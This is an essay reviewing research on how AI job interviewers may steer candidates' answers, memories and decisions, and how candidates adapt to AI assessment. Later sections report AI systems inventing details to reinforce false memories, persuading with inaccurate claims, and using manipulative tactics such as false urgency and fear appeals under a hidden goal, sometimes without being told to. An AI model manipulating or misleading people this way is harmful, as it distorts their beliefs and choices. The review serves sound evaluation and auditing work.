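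Even if steering affects all candidates equally, it is harmless only under certain conditions. According to *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data*, faking wouldn't spoil comparisons between people if it shifted everyone's score by the same amount on a scale with no limits. But real scales have limits, so if the top mark is 10, adding two points to candidates at 8, 9 and 10 gives all three a 10. A fixed pass mark causes a different problem, because adding a point to everyone lets through people who would otherwise have just failed.

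The same words don't influence everyone equally either. Pinger and Thon (2025), in *How to Attract Talent?*, ran a field experiment on a technology firm's job advertisements. Emphasising career advancement brought in more applications from men for entry-level jobs, while emphasising flexibility brought in more from both women and men. The experiment measured decisions to apply rather than interview answers, but an employer has no reason to assume that a sentence in an interview affects all candidates equally.

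### Helping candidates show what they can do

These objections don't necessarily rule out steering with unequal effects, because scores are already unequal before any steering, for reasons that have nothing to do with ability. Some people promote themselves and others leave things out. *Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation* (Du, Dwork and colleagues, 2026) cites LinkedIn's finding that American women listed 11% fewer skills on their profiles than men with similar occupations and experience, so an employer comparing those profiles would partly be comparing how modest people are.

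Suppose Ben is modest and comes across as a 5, while Ana comes across as the 6 she is. If asking for an example adds two points to Ben's score and none to Ana's, he scores 7 and she scores 6, which is the right order. These are the same two effects as before, with the candidates swapped. So it makes more sense for a developer to aim for a score whose remaining errors are unrelated to how people present themselves than to insist that every prompt help everyone equally.

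Du and colleagues built a system with that aim. It reads a person's description of themselves, chooses further questions from a fixed list written by humans, and estimates the probability f that the person has a particular skill. It learns to choose questions that lead to confident estimates, with confidence defined as 2|f − 0.5|, so an estimate of 0.5 has a confidence of 0 and an estimate of 0.9 has one of 0.8. Because a confident estimate can be wrong, they also train the part that makes the estimates to match the correct answers.

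The researchers then add a fairness condition called multi-accuracy:

|E[c(x) · (f(x) − y)]| ≤ ε

Here x is the conversation, c(x) is a personality score such as extroversion, and y is 1 if the person has the skill and 0 if they don't. The error is f(x) − y. The condition keeps the average product of the personality score and the error close to zero. If the system regularly overrated extroverts, the errors would be positive where extroversion was high, and the average would rise.

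In the test, the system had to decide whether simulated users had leadership skills, and it could ask two questions. Correcting for personality cut the measure of unfairness from 0.048 to 0.002, against a target of 0.01, and raised accuracy from 93.7% to 100%. These results are less impressive than they sound, partly because only 20% of the users had the skill, so a system that always answered "no" would have been right 80% of the time. The simulated users were also truthful, and "asking a question" meant adding a skill to a user's profile and having a language model rewrite their summary. Real people who are modest may stay modest when asked for more, and people who boast may welcome another chance to do so.

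Reassurance is harder to evaluate. For *Selling and Smooth-Talking*, Wilhelmy, Kleinmann and colleagues (2017) coded videos of 153 real interviews by human interviewers and surveyed the applicants before and after. Applicants who noticed more praise for themselves reported better moods and more confidence in their interviewing ability afterwards. But the interviewers may have praised people who were already doing well, and a confident candidate doesn't necessarily give more informative answers.

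The safest ways for an AI interviewer to help don't involve judging the answer. It can explain an unclear question, tell everyone they may take a minute to think, or ask for an example whenever an answer lacks one. Praise such as "That's a great example" is riskier because it also signals to the candidate what to say more of.

### Discouraging lies

Lies are a serious source of unequal effects, because a candidate who invents a successful project gains points that an honest rival doesn't. *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (2026) notes that faking changes people's rank order on personality questionnaires. *Individual Difference Variables and the Occurrence and Effectiveness of Faking Behavior* warns that the same could happen in interviews, and cites earlier research that found an average of more than two lies per interview. Steering that stopped people from lying would protect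 honest candidates from this distortion. It might also help the would-be liars, because people who get jobs through false signals may find that they don't fit in, as Charbonneau, Spence and colleagues (2021) propose in *Unintended Consequences of Interview Faking*.

Not everyone agrees that faking makes an interview less useful. The psychologist Nicolas Roulin points out that people who can work out what a company wants, and adapt to it, may have social skills that the job needs. *Tell me sweet little lies* (Buehl, Melchers and colleagues, 2018) compared interviews in which people answered honestly with ones in which they answered as applicants would. The applicant-style answers better predicted academic performance, while the honest answers better predicted contextual performance, which roughly means being helpful beyond one's assigned tasks. So the "true score" in the equation depends on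 what the employer wants to predict. This is a reason to tolerate some polish when hiring a salesperson, but not an invented nursing qualification.

An employer can also deal with exaggeration without warning anybody. One method is to require applicants to support their answers with details. *Tell Me Some More* (Levashina, Morgeson and Campion, 2012) studied this among 16,304 applicants. Another is to give no credit for empty boasts. When Stuart and colleagues added exchanges in which applicants boasted, the probabilities from their chosen scoring component barely changed in almost every test. They usually rose when an applicant offered new evidence. A detailed lie would presumably pass for evidence, so this method handles boasting better than fabrication.

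Some people doubt that candidates owe a machine honesty. An essay published by GeekWire uses the principles of Immanuel Kant, a philosopher famous for condemning all lies, to defend lying to screening chatbots. Kant thought that a lie treats another person as a mere tool, because it makes them part of a plan they had no real chance to refuse. A chatbot is already a tool with no aims of its own, so on this argument a candidate doesn't wrong it by feeding it the keywords it seems to reward. The essay adds that candidates can't tell what criteria the system uses, and can describe themselves more fully once they reach a human.

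This argument overlooks the other people involved. A false qualification on a paper form deceives the employer who relies on it, and so does a false answer to a chatbot. An honest applicant may also lose a place because of the lie. Candidates therefore seem to owe about as much honesty in an AI interview as in a human one. That still leaves them some room in how they present themselves. The Psychologist describes research in which people agreed that describing one's skills is fine and fabricating details is not, with playing down weaknesses somewhere in between. An employer whose interviewer bluffs or fakes sympathy has little standing to complain about lies, but those lies are still unfair to the other candidates.

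### Persuading candidates to take the job

Candidates often want to hear why a job is worth taking, and an employer may reasonably tell them. The difficulty comes from selling the job and assessing the candidate in the same conversation. In the laboratory study *Do interviewers sell themselves short?*, Cable and Carson (2013) had some human interviewers focus on attracting applicants and others on evaluating them. The first group judged applicants' self-esteem and belief in their own competence less accurately.

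Cable and Carson then studied real interviews with MBA applicants and teachers. Interviewers' ratings predicted who would do well later when the interviewers focused on evaluation, but not when they focused on selling. Fradera (2014), in *Why job interviewers should focus on the candidates, not selling their organisation*, adds that interviewers who only evaluated were less confident of picking the best applicants than those who sold. Employers therefore can't use an interviewer's confidence to judge whether selling has made an assessment less accurate.

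Cable and Carson suggest that judging a person takes effort and that other goals get in the way. An AI interviewer may not have this limitation, especially if one component asks the questions and another scores the answers, as in Stuart and colleagues' system. But the sales pitch would still influence the answers being scored. A candidate who has just heard how much the company values independence is likely to describe themselves as independent. The simplest solution is to finish the assessment before starting the sales pitch.

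The sales pitch could follow the model of the realistic job preview, which tells candidates both the good and the bad about a job. QIC-WD's *Realistic Job Previews* (2020), written for child welfare agencies, summarises four meta-analyses. In randomised field experiments, people who saw a preview understood the role somewhat better, expected less of the job, and thought the organisation more honest but less attractive. The effects on retention and performance were small.

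Candour doesn't necessarily drive candidates away. *Effects of realistic job previews on multiple organizational outcomes* (Phillips, 1998), a meta-analysis of 40 studies, found that people who received previews were generally less likely to drop out of the hiring process. Even so, QIC-WD suggests that organisations short of applicants could show the preview after hiring, when it seems to reduce turnover slightly more. That may help an employer keep staff, but it doesn't work as a standard for honest persuasion, because by then the person has already decided to take the job.

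Avoiding false statements isn't enough either. Adrjan, Balgova and colleagues, in *Job Ads as Signals*, found that advertising one benefit, such as a public transport pass or working from home, changed what workers believed about features of the job that the advertisement didn't mention. Advertising higher pay, for example, led people to expect more stress. An AI interviewer that mentions only home working could therefore give candidates a false idea of the hours. The employer could ask candidates what they now expect the job to be like and correct any mistakes before they accept.

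Wilhelmy and colleagues found that applicants who noticed more praise for the organisation thought it more prestigious afterwards. A trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, covering about 2,000 new workers at a Chinese electronics factory, could help separate the effects of good and bad news about a job. It compares a video about factory life and its strict rules with the same video plus information about career prospects. Telling candidates about these prospects can be honest persuasion if the prospects are real and the candidates still hear about the rules.

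### Changing candidates' values or conduct

Suppose a hospital is hiring a clerk to handle patients' records. Its AI interviewer could try to find out how careful candidates are with confidential information, or try to make them more careful. To do the second, it might describe the harm a leak did to one patient and then invite the candidate to reconsider an earlier answer. The aim is good and the story could be true and relevant, so this needn't be manipulation.

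But a candidate who needs the job has good reason to agree, whether or not the story has convinced them. In *Faking to Fit in*, Roulin and Krings (2020) argue that applicants adapt their answers to display the personality that best matches the hiring organisation's culture. In an interview experiment reported in *The Effect of Organizational Culture on Faking in the Job Interview*, however, Canagasuriam and Roulin (2021) found that the culture didn't change how much people faked, though it did indirectly affect how they faked their agreeableness and honesty, through their ideas about the ideal candidate. An interviewer that argues for carefulness gives every candidate the same clear idea of what the hospital wants.

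Some invented numbers show why this damages the assessment. Suppose 60 of 100 candidates are careful and 40 are careless. Before hearing the story, 90% of the careful candidates and 30% of the careless ones give careful answers. That makes 54 + 12 = 66 careful answers, 82% of them from careful candidates. After the story, all the careful candidates and 90% of the careless ones give careful answers. That makes 60 + 36 = 96 careful answers, but only 62.5% of them come from careful candidates, hardly better than the 60% the hospital would get by picking at random.

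Now suppose the story actually persuades 10 of the 40 careless candidates, and 90% of the other 30 still pretend to be careful. Then 97 candidates (70 + 27) would give careful answers instead of 96. The steering has made the answers much less useful for assessment, and the hospital couldn't tell from these totals whether it had persuaded a quarter of the careless candidates or none of them.

A defender might hope that pretending to agree will turn into real agreement. Psychologists have studied a similar effect, in which people who argue for something they don't believe come to believe it a little more. Vaidis and colleagues tested it across many laboratories in *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* (2024). Students who wrote an essay against their own view shifted their attitudes more than students who wrote a neutral one. But according to the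 Association for Psychological Science, students who could choose whether to argue for higher tuition fees changed their minds no more than those who had to. That conflicts with the classic theory, in which people change their attitudes because freely choosing to say something they don't believe makes them uncomfortable.

So pretended agreement might have some effect, but a shift in students' attitudes doesn't show that a clerk would handle patient records carefully for years. Even if the clerk did become more careful, the hospital would have bypassed their judgment if the change came from having to say the right thing to get a job, and not from a reason the story gave them. Most of the people it influenced this way would never work there, and it is hard to see what right an employer has to reform the values of people it turns down.

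The hospital has better options. It can test carefulness with a sample task, such as deciding who should receive a record, and train the person it hires. If a candidate wrongly thinks that staff may look up their neighbours' records, the interviewer can correct the mistake after the scored part.

### Who does the choosing

The arguments so far treat an interview as a means to better hiring. Bhargava and Assadi (2023), in *Hiring, Algorithms, and Choice*, argue that interviews also matter because people value choosing whom they work with. They first note that interviews are expensive, and cite an estimate that decisions based on interviews account for at most 10% of the variation in job performance. Algorithms often predict performance at least as well. If prediction were all that mattered, employers should give up human interviews as soon as something cheaper predicted better.

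To solve the puzzle, they borrow an account of choice from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who distinguishes three kinds of value:

- **Instrumental value** comes from getting a better result. Someone who picks the colour of their own car is likelier to get one they enjoy.
- **Representative value** comes from what a choice expresses. A present for a partner means more if the giver chose it, even if the partner would have chosen better.
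- **Symbolic value** comes from having the standing to decide. An adult whose bedtime is up to a sleep specialist might sleep better and still find the arrangement humiliating.

A firm that lets an algorithm choose its staff may lose the second and third kinds of value, no matter how well the algorithm chooses. Bhargava and Assadi consider this a moral reason to have people keep making hiring decisions, though other reasons can outweigh it.

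Bhargava and Assadi's theory is about who makes the hiring decision and doesn't depend much on who asks the questions. They use "the interview process" to mean hiring by human decision-makers, whether those people rely on interviews, tests or samples of work. An AI that interviews candidates and leaves the choice to a manager could therefore satisfy the theory, and this is roughly how Stuart and colleagues intend their system to be used. Bhargava and Assadi also suggest a compromise in which an algorithm does the first screening and a member of the organisation makes the final decision.

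Steering makes that compromise less satisfactory. Suppose a manager hires someone because the transcript shows great enthusiasm for teamwork, but the AI interviewer had encouraged that enthusiasm. The manager still made the choice, but it reflects their own judgment of the candidate less than they think.

Bhargava and Assadi consider the objection that most employees have no say in hiring and don't feel demeaned by it. They reply that symbolic value depends on what people in a workplace or industry normally expect to decide, so it is weaker where nobody expects a say. Another objection is that firms already hand hiring to outside recruiters. They reply that a firm that defers to a recruiter loses the same value as one that defers to an algorithm, while a firm that only takes advice does not. They also accept that accuracy may matter more when the stakes are high, as in choosing an airline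 pilot.

Their compromise has a more awkward problem, which they acknowledge. Research on statistical prediction suggests that people who overrule a good algorithm whenever a case seems special do worse overall than people who always follow it. Managers may therefore have to give up some accuracy to exercise real judgment, since always following the algorithm isn't choosing. Bhargava and Assadi reject the argument an employer could make that it chose when it picked the software and wrote the instructions, because those decisions don't restore the choice of a colleague.

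The theory seems strongest for a small team hiring someone it will work with every day, and rather weak for a warehouse taking on 300 people for Christmas. It is also more about employers than candidates, though Bhargava and Assadi observe that candidates can learn about their future colleagues and the workplace from a human interview, and may lose this when an algorithm takes over. One could extend their argument to candidates, who also choose whom they work with and have reason to want that choice to express their own judgment. If an AI interviewer steers them into accepting a job, the choice expresses less of their own judgment, even if the job turns out to suit them.

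### One interviewer and thousands of candidates

A recruiter who flatters or intimidates people affects only the candidates that recruiter meets, and the next recruiter will probably behave differently. A popular AI interviewer may flatter or intimidate candidates in the same way at every company that uses it. Bhargava and Assadi mention two related worries from other writers, that algorithms will exclude the same people everywhere and that algorithms will make organisations too alike.

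Suppose a candidate applies to five employers, and each interviewer has a 20% chance of leading the candidate into a misrepresentative answer. If the chances are independent, the chance that all five do so is about 0.03% (0.2⁵). If all five employers use one system that always affects this candidate in the same way, the chance is 20%. The real difference would be smaller, because human recruiters share many prejudices and employers can give the same software different instructions.

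Shared habits could also reinforce themselves. A post on the blog elmerdata.ai, *“What Do You Think of AI?” Asked the Interviewer*, imagines a system that marks down candidates who are sceptical of AI. Companies would then hire more enthusiasts, who would approve more AI. This scenario is speculative, but steering could have a similar result without unfair scoring if the interviewer's enthusiasm for AI led sceptical candidates to keep quiet.

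Scale also has advantages, because an employer can correct one system for everybody at once but can't easily find out what hundreds of recruiters say in private meetings, let alone change it. In Du and colleagues' design, anyone interested can inspect the whole list of questions in advance, and the same answers always lead to the same probabilities for the next question. A system that writes its own questions is harder to inspect, though an auditor can still run it repeatedly on simulated candidates. The elmerdata.ai post proposes testing a system with candidates who differ only in their opinion of AI. An auditor could reverse this test by keeping the candidate the same, changing one of the interviewer's remarks, and checking whether the candidate's answers change.

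The employer's responsibility grows with the number of interviews. If a remark changes one answer in a hundred, a recruiter who interviews 50 people a year would never notice, and nobody could fairly blame them for it. In a million interviews with one question each, the same remark would change 10,000 answers, and an employer running that many interviews could find the effect by leaving the remark out of half of them.

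## Experiments on whether AI questioning changes beliefs and memories

Researchers have run many experiments on AI systems that question people or argue with them, but almost none of the experiments involved hiring. Most participants were paid survey-takers who discussed politics or tried to remember a video. Nobody stood to win or lose a job, and none of the experiments measured a decision about a job. They can show that a way of asking questions can change what people believe or remember, but not how much it would affect a job candidate.

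### An interviewer told not to lead

*An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI interviewer that had no instructions to change anyone's mind. The researchers asked 2,243 American adults whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay legally, and whether higher tariffs would be good for the country. They instructed the AI to find out why people held their views using at most three follow-up questions, to ask one question at a time, and to avoid leading questions.

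The researchers divided people at random into five groups:

- Multiple-choice questions only, as a control.
- Multiple-choice questions, each followed by a fixed question: "Why do you hold this position on this issue?"
- Multiple-choice questions, each followed by an AI interview.
- An AI interview on each subject, followed by the multiple-choice question.
- AI interviews only.

People who talked to the AI first gave answers on immigration that were 0.35 points more favourable to legal status, on a seven-point scale, than people in the other groups. There was no such effect on tariffs. The immigration result may not be due to the AI's questions, because the people who talked to the AI had also thought about the subject before seeing any answer options, and the survey then asked them to sum up now that they had "thought it through". No group answered a fixed open question first, so the experiment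 can't separate the AI's influence from the influence of thinking before choosing an answer.

The fixed "why?" question allows a better comparison. People answered some multiple-choice questions about personality and politics, then answered them again later. The table shows how much more their answers changed than those of the control group, who had no follow-up.

| Difference from the control group | Fixed "why?" | AI interview |
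|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer on immigration | +6 percentage points | +13 percentage points |
| Changed their answer on tariffs | +3 percentage points | +8 percentage points |
| Moved away from the middle on immigration | +0.057 scale points | +0.064 scale points |
| Moved away from the middle on tariffs | +0.024 scale points | +0.045 scale points |

All four AI effects were statistically distinguishable from zero, but only the first of the "why?" effects was. Even so, the two figures for polarisation on immigration are nearly the same, which suggests that explaining a view pushes people slightly towards the extremes whether or not an AI is asking. The average shift of 0.064 is tiny, equivalent to about six people in every hundred moving one step towards an extreme and nobody else moving.

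The AI had a clearer advantage in getting people to change their answers at all, with at least twice the effect of the fixed question. But it also led them to write more than twice as many words and to give, on average, 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs. Adding a group that answered three or four fixed questions would help show whether the effect comes from the AI's tailored questions or only from people explaining more.

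The order of the questions also affected which reasons people gave. Supporters of tariffs were more likely to mention domestic production if the AI interview came after the multiple-choice question, and more likely to mention protecting jobs if it came before. An employer that scores candidates' reasons could therefore score the same person differently depending on what it asked first.

The AI broke its instructions in about half of the interviews, nearly always by asking two questions at once. Bias was much rarer. A language model that checked the transcripts flagged the interviewer for correcting people in about 6% of interviews and for pushing back in about 5%, and many of the flagged pushbacks were only requests for examples. Open bias therefore probably explains little of the change in people's answers.

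Instructions that work for one model may also fail for another. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) wrote neutral instructions for GPT-4o to interview 571 people in Germany about migration. When they tried the newer GPT-5 before the study began, it lost focus and asked far too many probing questions, so they went back to GPT-4o. An employer's AI interviewer could likewise become pushier if the supplier changes the underlying model, even if the instructions stay the same.

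Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025) advises researchers to treat AI interviewing as a possible cause of changes in attitude. That seems sensible for employers too. A call-centre applicant who agrees to night shifts and then has to explain why may become surer of their answer as they explain it. The survey's numbers probably don't apply to job interviews, though, because survey-takers could change their answers freely, while an applicant who does so may look unreliable and so could stick to an answer they no longer believe.

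### Leading questions and memory

The wording of a question can alter a memory. In a classic experiment by Loftus and Palmer, people who had watched a film of a car accident gave different estimates of the cars' speed depending on whether the question used the verb "hit" or "contacted". *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot would make such effects stronger.

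In one experiment, 200 people watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery. A control group went straight to a memory test. Everyone else first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

Some people answered these questions on an online form and others answered a scripted chatbot. The rest talked to a chatbot based on a large language model, which the researchers had told to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. When someone accepted that there had been a car, although there had not, this chatbot told them they were right, praised their attention to detail and added that the camera had probably recorded the vehicle. The table gives the average share of the five misleading details that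 people falsely remembered.

| Group | Straight away | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Agreeing chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The agreeing chatbot produced 1.7 times as many immediate false memories as the form. The scripted chatbot didn't differ significantly from the form, so the chat format alone was probably not the main cause. Agreement and elaboration are more likely causes, but the agreeing chatbot confirmed answers, praised people and invented details all at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The gap between this chatbot and the form shrank from 14.8 percentage points to 7.6 within a week because people who had used the form made more mistakes. People who had talked to the agreeing chatbot were still more confident in their false memories than the control group.

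This is an early result from one video and a chatbot instructed to reinforce mistakes. Few employers would write such instructions. But Zhang and colleagues' InterviewBot often expressed approval without being instructed to endorse people's views, so milder reinforcement could happen by accident.

In a follow-up, *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or a misleading summary of it, others discussed it with an honest or a misleading chatbot, and a control group did neither. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* adds that people who talked to the misleading chatbot were the least confident in what they remembered. This finding about confidence differs from the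 robbery experiment's, perhaps because the chatbot in that experiment kept telling people they were right.

The follow-up resembles a candidate reading a job advertisement and then discussing it with an AI interviewer. If the advertisement mentions "some weekend work" and the interviewer calls it "the odd Saturday", the candidate may later remember reading the interviewer's phrase in the advertisement. The employer can reduce this risk by sending the terms in writing before the candidate decides.

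Pictures can have a similar effect. The MIT Media Lab reports that people in its study who saw AI-generated videos made from AI-edited versions of images later had about twice as many false recollections as people who saw the unedited images. This could matter when an employer shows candidates AI-enhanced footage of a workplace they have already visited.

Candidates could also come to misremember their own work. Suppose a candidate says that their team cut delivery times, and the interviewer replies, "Leading that project must have been hard." The candidate didn't lead it but lets the remark pass, and after three more questions about their leadership, they might half believe that they did. The robbery experiment can't show how likely this is. Its participants knew only what they had seen in a short video of strangers, whereas candidates usually know their own projects well. But the participants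 had nothing to gain from remembering a car, while a candidate benefits from having led the project. If the false memory lasted a week, the candidate could repeat it in good faith to a hiring manager.

Talking to a chatbot can also protect memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, witnesses to a mock event gave a first account to a carefully managed chatbot, gave one to a person, or gave none. A week later, a human interviewer questioned all of them in person. Those who had already given an account, whether to the chatbot or to a person, remembered more and made fewer mistakes, apparently because they had practised recalling the event.

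An interviewer's wording can affect what people remember. *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* explains that, in interviews with children, requests such as "Tell me what happened" can help a child recall freely, while suggestive questions may create false memories. In a job interview, an open question such as "What was your part in the project?" is safer than a suggestive one. Employers could also send candidates open questions a few days early, which might help them remember real examples.

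### Chatbots that take sides

Chatbots that disagree with people may be better at changing their opinions than chatbots that agree, although agreement may reinforce false memories. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 people discuss whether economic growth helps protect the environment. One chatbot opposed whatever the person argued, another reinforced it, and a third gave an argument for each side. Of those who talked to the opposing chatbot, 59% changed their position, compared with 33% for the reinforcing chatbot and 31% for the balanced one. A move from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change.

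The groups were small, and the chatbots used GPT-3.5, which was several years old when the study came out. The difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant, but the difference between the opposing and reinforcing chatbots (16 of 27 people versus 9 of 27) narrowly missed the usual threshold (p ≈ 0.056). Everyone talked to a chatbot, so it is unclear how many people would have changed their position without one.

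A job candidate would probably interpret disagreement from an AI interviewer differently than a survey-taker would, who can consider whether the objection is a good one. The candidate may take it as a sign that their answer scored badly, and back down for that reason. Even in the experiment, people trusted the opposing chatbot less than the others, although they often thought it reasoned well.

After talking with the chatbot, each person discussed the same subject with a member of the research team, who followed a script and disagreed with them. People who had talked with the reinforcing chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of these exchanges, compared with 31% for people who had talked with the opposing one. Candidates who pass an AI interview often meet a manager next, so a flattering AI interviewer might make them more agreeable with the manager. But candidates already have strong reasons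 to be agreeable with a manager, so any added effect could be hard to see.

Another experiment suggests that the effect on people's views depends on who supplies the arguments. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, asked 527 Americans to argue for or against their own political views, either with an AI or in an essay. People who defended their views against the AI moved towards its side by 0.43 standard deviations more than people who defended their views in an essay. Among people who argued against their own views, those who argued with the AI moved no further than those who wrote an essay. Only 58 people wrote essays, so these comparisons are imprecise.

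In Austin and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the AI mostly just asked questions, and the answers that changed tended to become slightly more extreme. The two experiments differ in too many ways to support a firm conclusion, but together they suggest that an AI interviewer that makes arguments can move people in a direction its designer chooses. That is another reason to finish the assessment before the interviewer argues for anything.

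### AI that sets out to persuade

In the largest experiments, researchers gave the AI a position and told it to persuade people of it. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people's agreement by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

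Conversation with an AI model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. With one of the models, GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. If persuasion about jobs lasts as long as persuasion about politics, an AI interview might still influence a candidate who accepts a job a few weeks later.

The researchers then examined what made the AI more persuasive. Tailoring its messages to the person's characteristics or stated reasons added less than half a point on average. Telling the AI to focus on facts and evidence was much more effective. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was simply told to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

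The researchers also used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The AI drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of openly available models and made a small one about as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. An employer with enough records of accepted and rejected job offers could try the same method.

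More persuasive systems also tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, with almost 30% of its claims inaccurate. But the inaccurate claims don't seem to explain the persuasion. Telling one model to make up information increased its inaccurate claims but didn't make it significantly more persuasive. Honest employers could therefore limit an AI interviewer to checked facts about the job and probably lose little of its persuasive power.

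AI can now persuade better than skilled people, at least in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems moved people by 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did, and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. Eight hours of coaching based on the AI's performance narrowed the debaters' disadvantage but didn't remove it.

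The AI no longer did better than the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. Without those limits, it replied almost at once with about 294 words, while debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. An AI that interviews by voice is already partly limited in this way, because it would need about two minutes to say 294 words. A text interviewer isn't, so an employer that wants to limit a text interviewer's influence could keep its messages short. Short messages would also suit an interview, since the candidate should be doing most of the talking.

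These experiments were mostly about public policy, where people can change their minds without losing anything. Candidates know much more about their own sleep, family and rent than most people know about tariffs, so they may be harder to persuade about their own lives. They probably know less about the employer, and can't easily check what its interviewer tells them.

### From opinions to actions

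Taking a job is an action, and a method that changes opinions may not work equally well on actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports studies in which 14,779 British adults were asked to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A persuasive conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

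The AI versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first study and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. These correlations are imprecise because so few versions were compared, and all eight strategies raised signatures by similar amounts. But the result for factual information was fairly consistent. Giving people facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the weakest of the eight for getting signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the AI combine all the others raised signatures the most, by 23.7 points.

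The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who did. If hiring works similarly, an AI interviewer would most influence the decisions of candidates who already like the idea of the job but haven't committed themselves. The comparison is loose, because signing a petition takes a minute and taking a job can mean giving up another one. But AI can also influence decisions that involve money. In the experiments with debaters and other human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

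In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants made choices about public policy, investments or health supplements after talking to Gemini 3 Pro or reading a set of one-sided cards. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as getting people to favour the riskier investment. They also told one version to use manipulative tactics, including false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt, and told the other not to deceive people or invent information.

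In the policy conversations, at least one such tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the version given only the hidden goal. So an employer that tells its AI interviewer to fill the night shift, without saying how, can't assume it won't pressure candidates.

The model didn't reliably influence people more when it was more manipulative. The two versions often had similar effects on what people believed and did, and people were less likely to go along with the model in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. Such appeals may have put people off, or the model may have used them more on people who were already resisting. Either way, an auditor who only counted manipulative phrases could misjudge an interviewer's effect on candidates, but measuring only that effect could miss manipulation that failed.

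The results also varied by subject and country. The model did best compared with the cards on investments, where people who had talked to it were more likely to change their allocation and to stake bonus money on it. On health, the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. People in India usually responded differently from those in Britain and the United States. If results about investments don't predict results about supplements, they are a poor basis for predicting how candidates will respond to a job offer.

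## How candidates change their answers for an AI

An AI interviewer can influence candidates before it asks them anything. Someone who expects an AI to judge them may decide in advance which qualities to stress and which to play down. Most of the changes in opinions and memories, by contrast, came from what an AI said during a conversation. Impression management is psychologists' term for a candidate's efforts to control how they come across. It can be honest, such as choosing one's best true example, or deceptive (also called faking), such as inventing an example.

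### The AI assessment effect

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. People described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expected an AI, rather than a human, to assess them. The researchers call this the AI assessment effect. In their explanation, people think an AI gives more weight to analytical ability than to emotion or intuition, so they present themselves to match. People don't need to know anything about the particular system to do this. In most of the studies, the researchers told participants only that an AI, an algorithm or a person would assess them.

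In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a made-up college that would assess how they approached a task. The researchers didn't say what the task was, so participants couldn't infer from it that logic would work better than instinct. Compared with people who expected a human assessor, those who expected an AI agreed more with statements such as "I would figure things out logically" and less with "I would go by what felt good to me". They also thought their assessor put more emphasis on analytical qualities, with an average rating of 5.79 out of 7 for the AI and 4.19 for the human.

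The table shows four of the comparisons. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary.

| Setting | People | Measure | AI assessor | Human assessor | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined college application | 513 | Analytical approach, 1 to 7 | 6.00 | 5.59 | 0.44 |
| Imagined job application | 1,166 | Thinking (1) to feeling (7) | 2.54 | 3.00 | 0.30 |
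| Freelance job on Upwork | 278 | Intuitive (1) to analytical (7) | 4.41 | 4.02 | 0.25 |
| Real application to a research pool | 1,789 | Ranking of traits, lower is more analytical | 16 | 18 | About 0.2 |

A d of 0.44 means that the average person expecting an AI described themselves as more analytical than about 67% of those expecting a human. A d of 0.2 lowers that to about 58%. The effect was smaller in the two settings where people were actually applying for something, but the measures also differed.

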